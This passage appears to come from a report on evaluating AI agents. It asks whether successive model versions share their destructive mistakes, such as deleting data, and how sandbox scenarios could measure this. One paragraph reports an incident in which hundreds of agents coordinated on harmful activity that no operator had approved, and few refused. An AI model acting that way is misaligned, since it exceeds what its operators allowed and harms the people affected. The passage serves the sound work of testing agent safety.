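A falling rate of destructive acts from one version to the next would be good news, but it would not measure how often the versions fail in the same situations. If two versions each destroy data in 1% of test scenarios, those scenarios could be identical or entirely different. When such acts are rare, a positive correlation can make both versions fail together much more often. Suppose each version destroys data in one situation in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, both versions would fail in the same situation about once in a million. With a correlation of 0.51, they would do so about once in 2,000.

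The 0.51 comes from an invented set of ordinary questions, and the true figure for destructive acts could be higher or lower. The benchmark studies justify starting from the cautious view that successive versions of a model usually share most of their errors, so an operator should not assume that last month's version would have stopped where this month's did not. Instruction-following tests are the most relevant, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have ignored an instruction, but testing whether a model follows instructions about exact wording or layout is still very different from testing whether it avoids destructive acts.

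Many copies of a model can misbehave together. Tieman and Markou cite the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and very few refused. Their account doesn't show whether agents on an older version would have refused more often.

Finding out whether two versions make the same destructive mistakes would take a large experiment. If an agent destroys nothing in 300 scenarios, its true rate of destructive acts could still be as high as 1%. For an act that happens once in 1,000 situations, a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and many more to measure how often two versions do it in the same scenarios. The practical alternative is to write scenarios in which an agent is more likely to do damage, such as a clean-up task with an ambiguous folder name. In a sandbox, the tester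 would then run each scenario many times on both versions, as Xu and Wu did with their questions, and publish the results for each scenario as well as the average.
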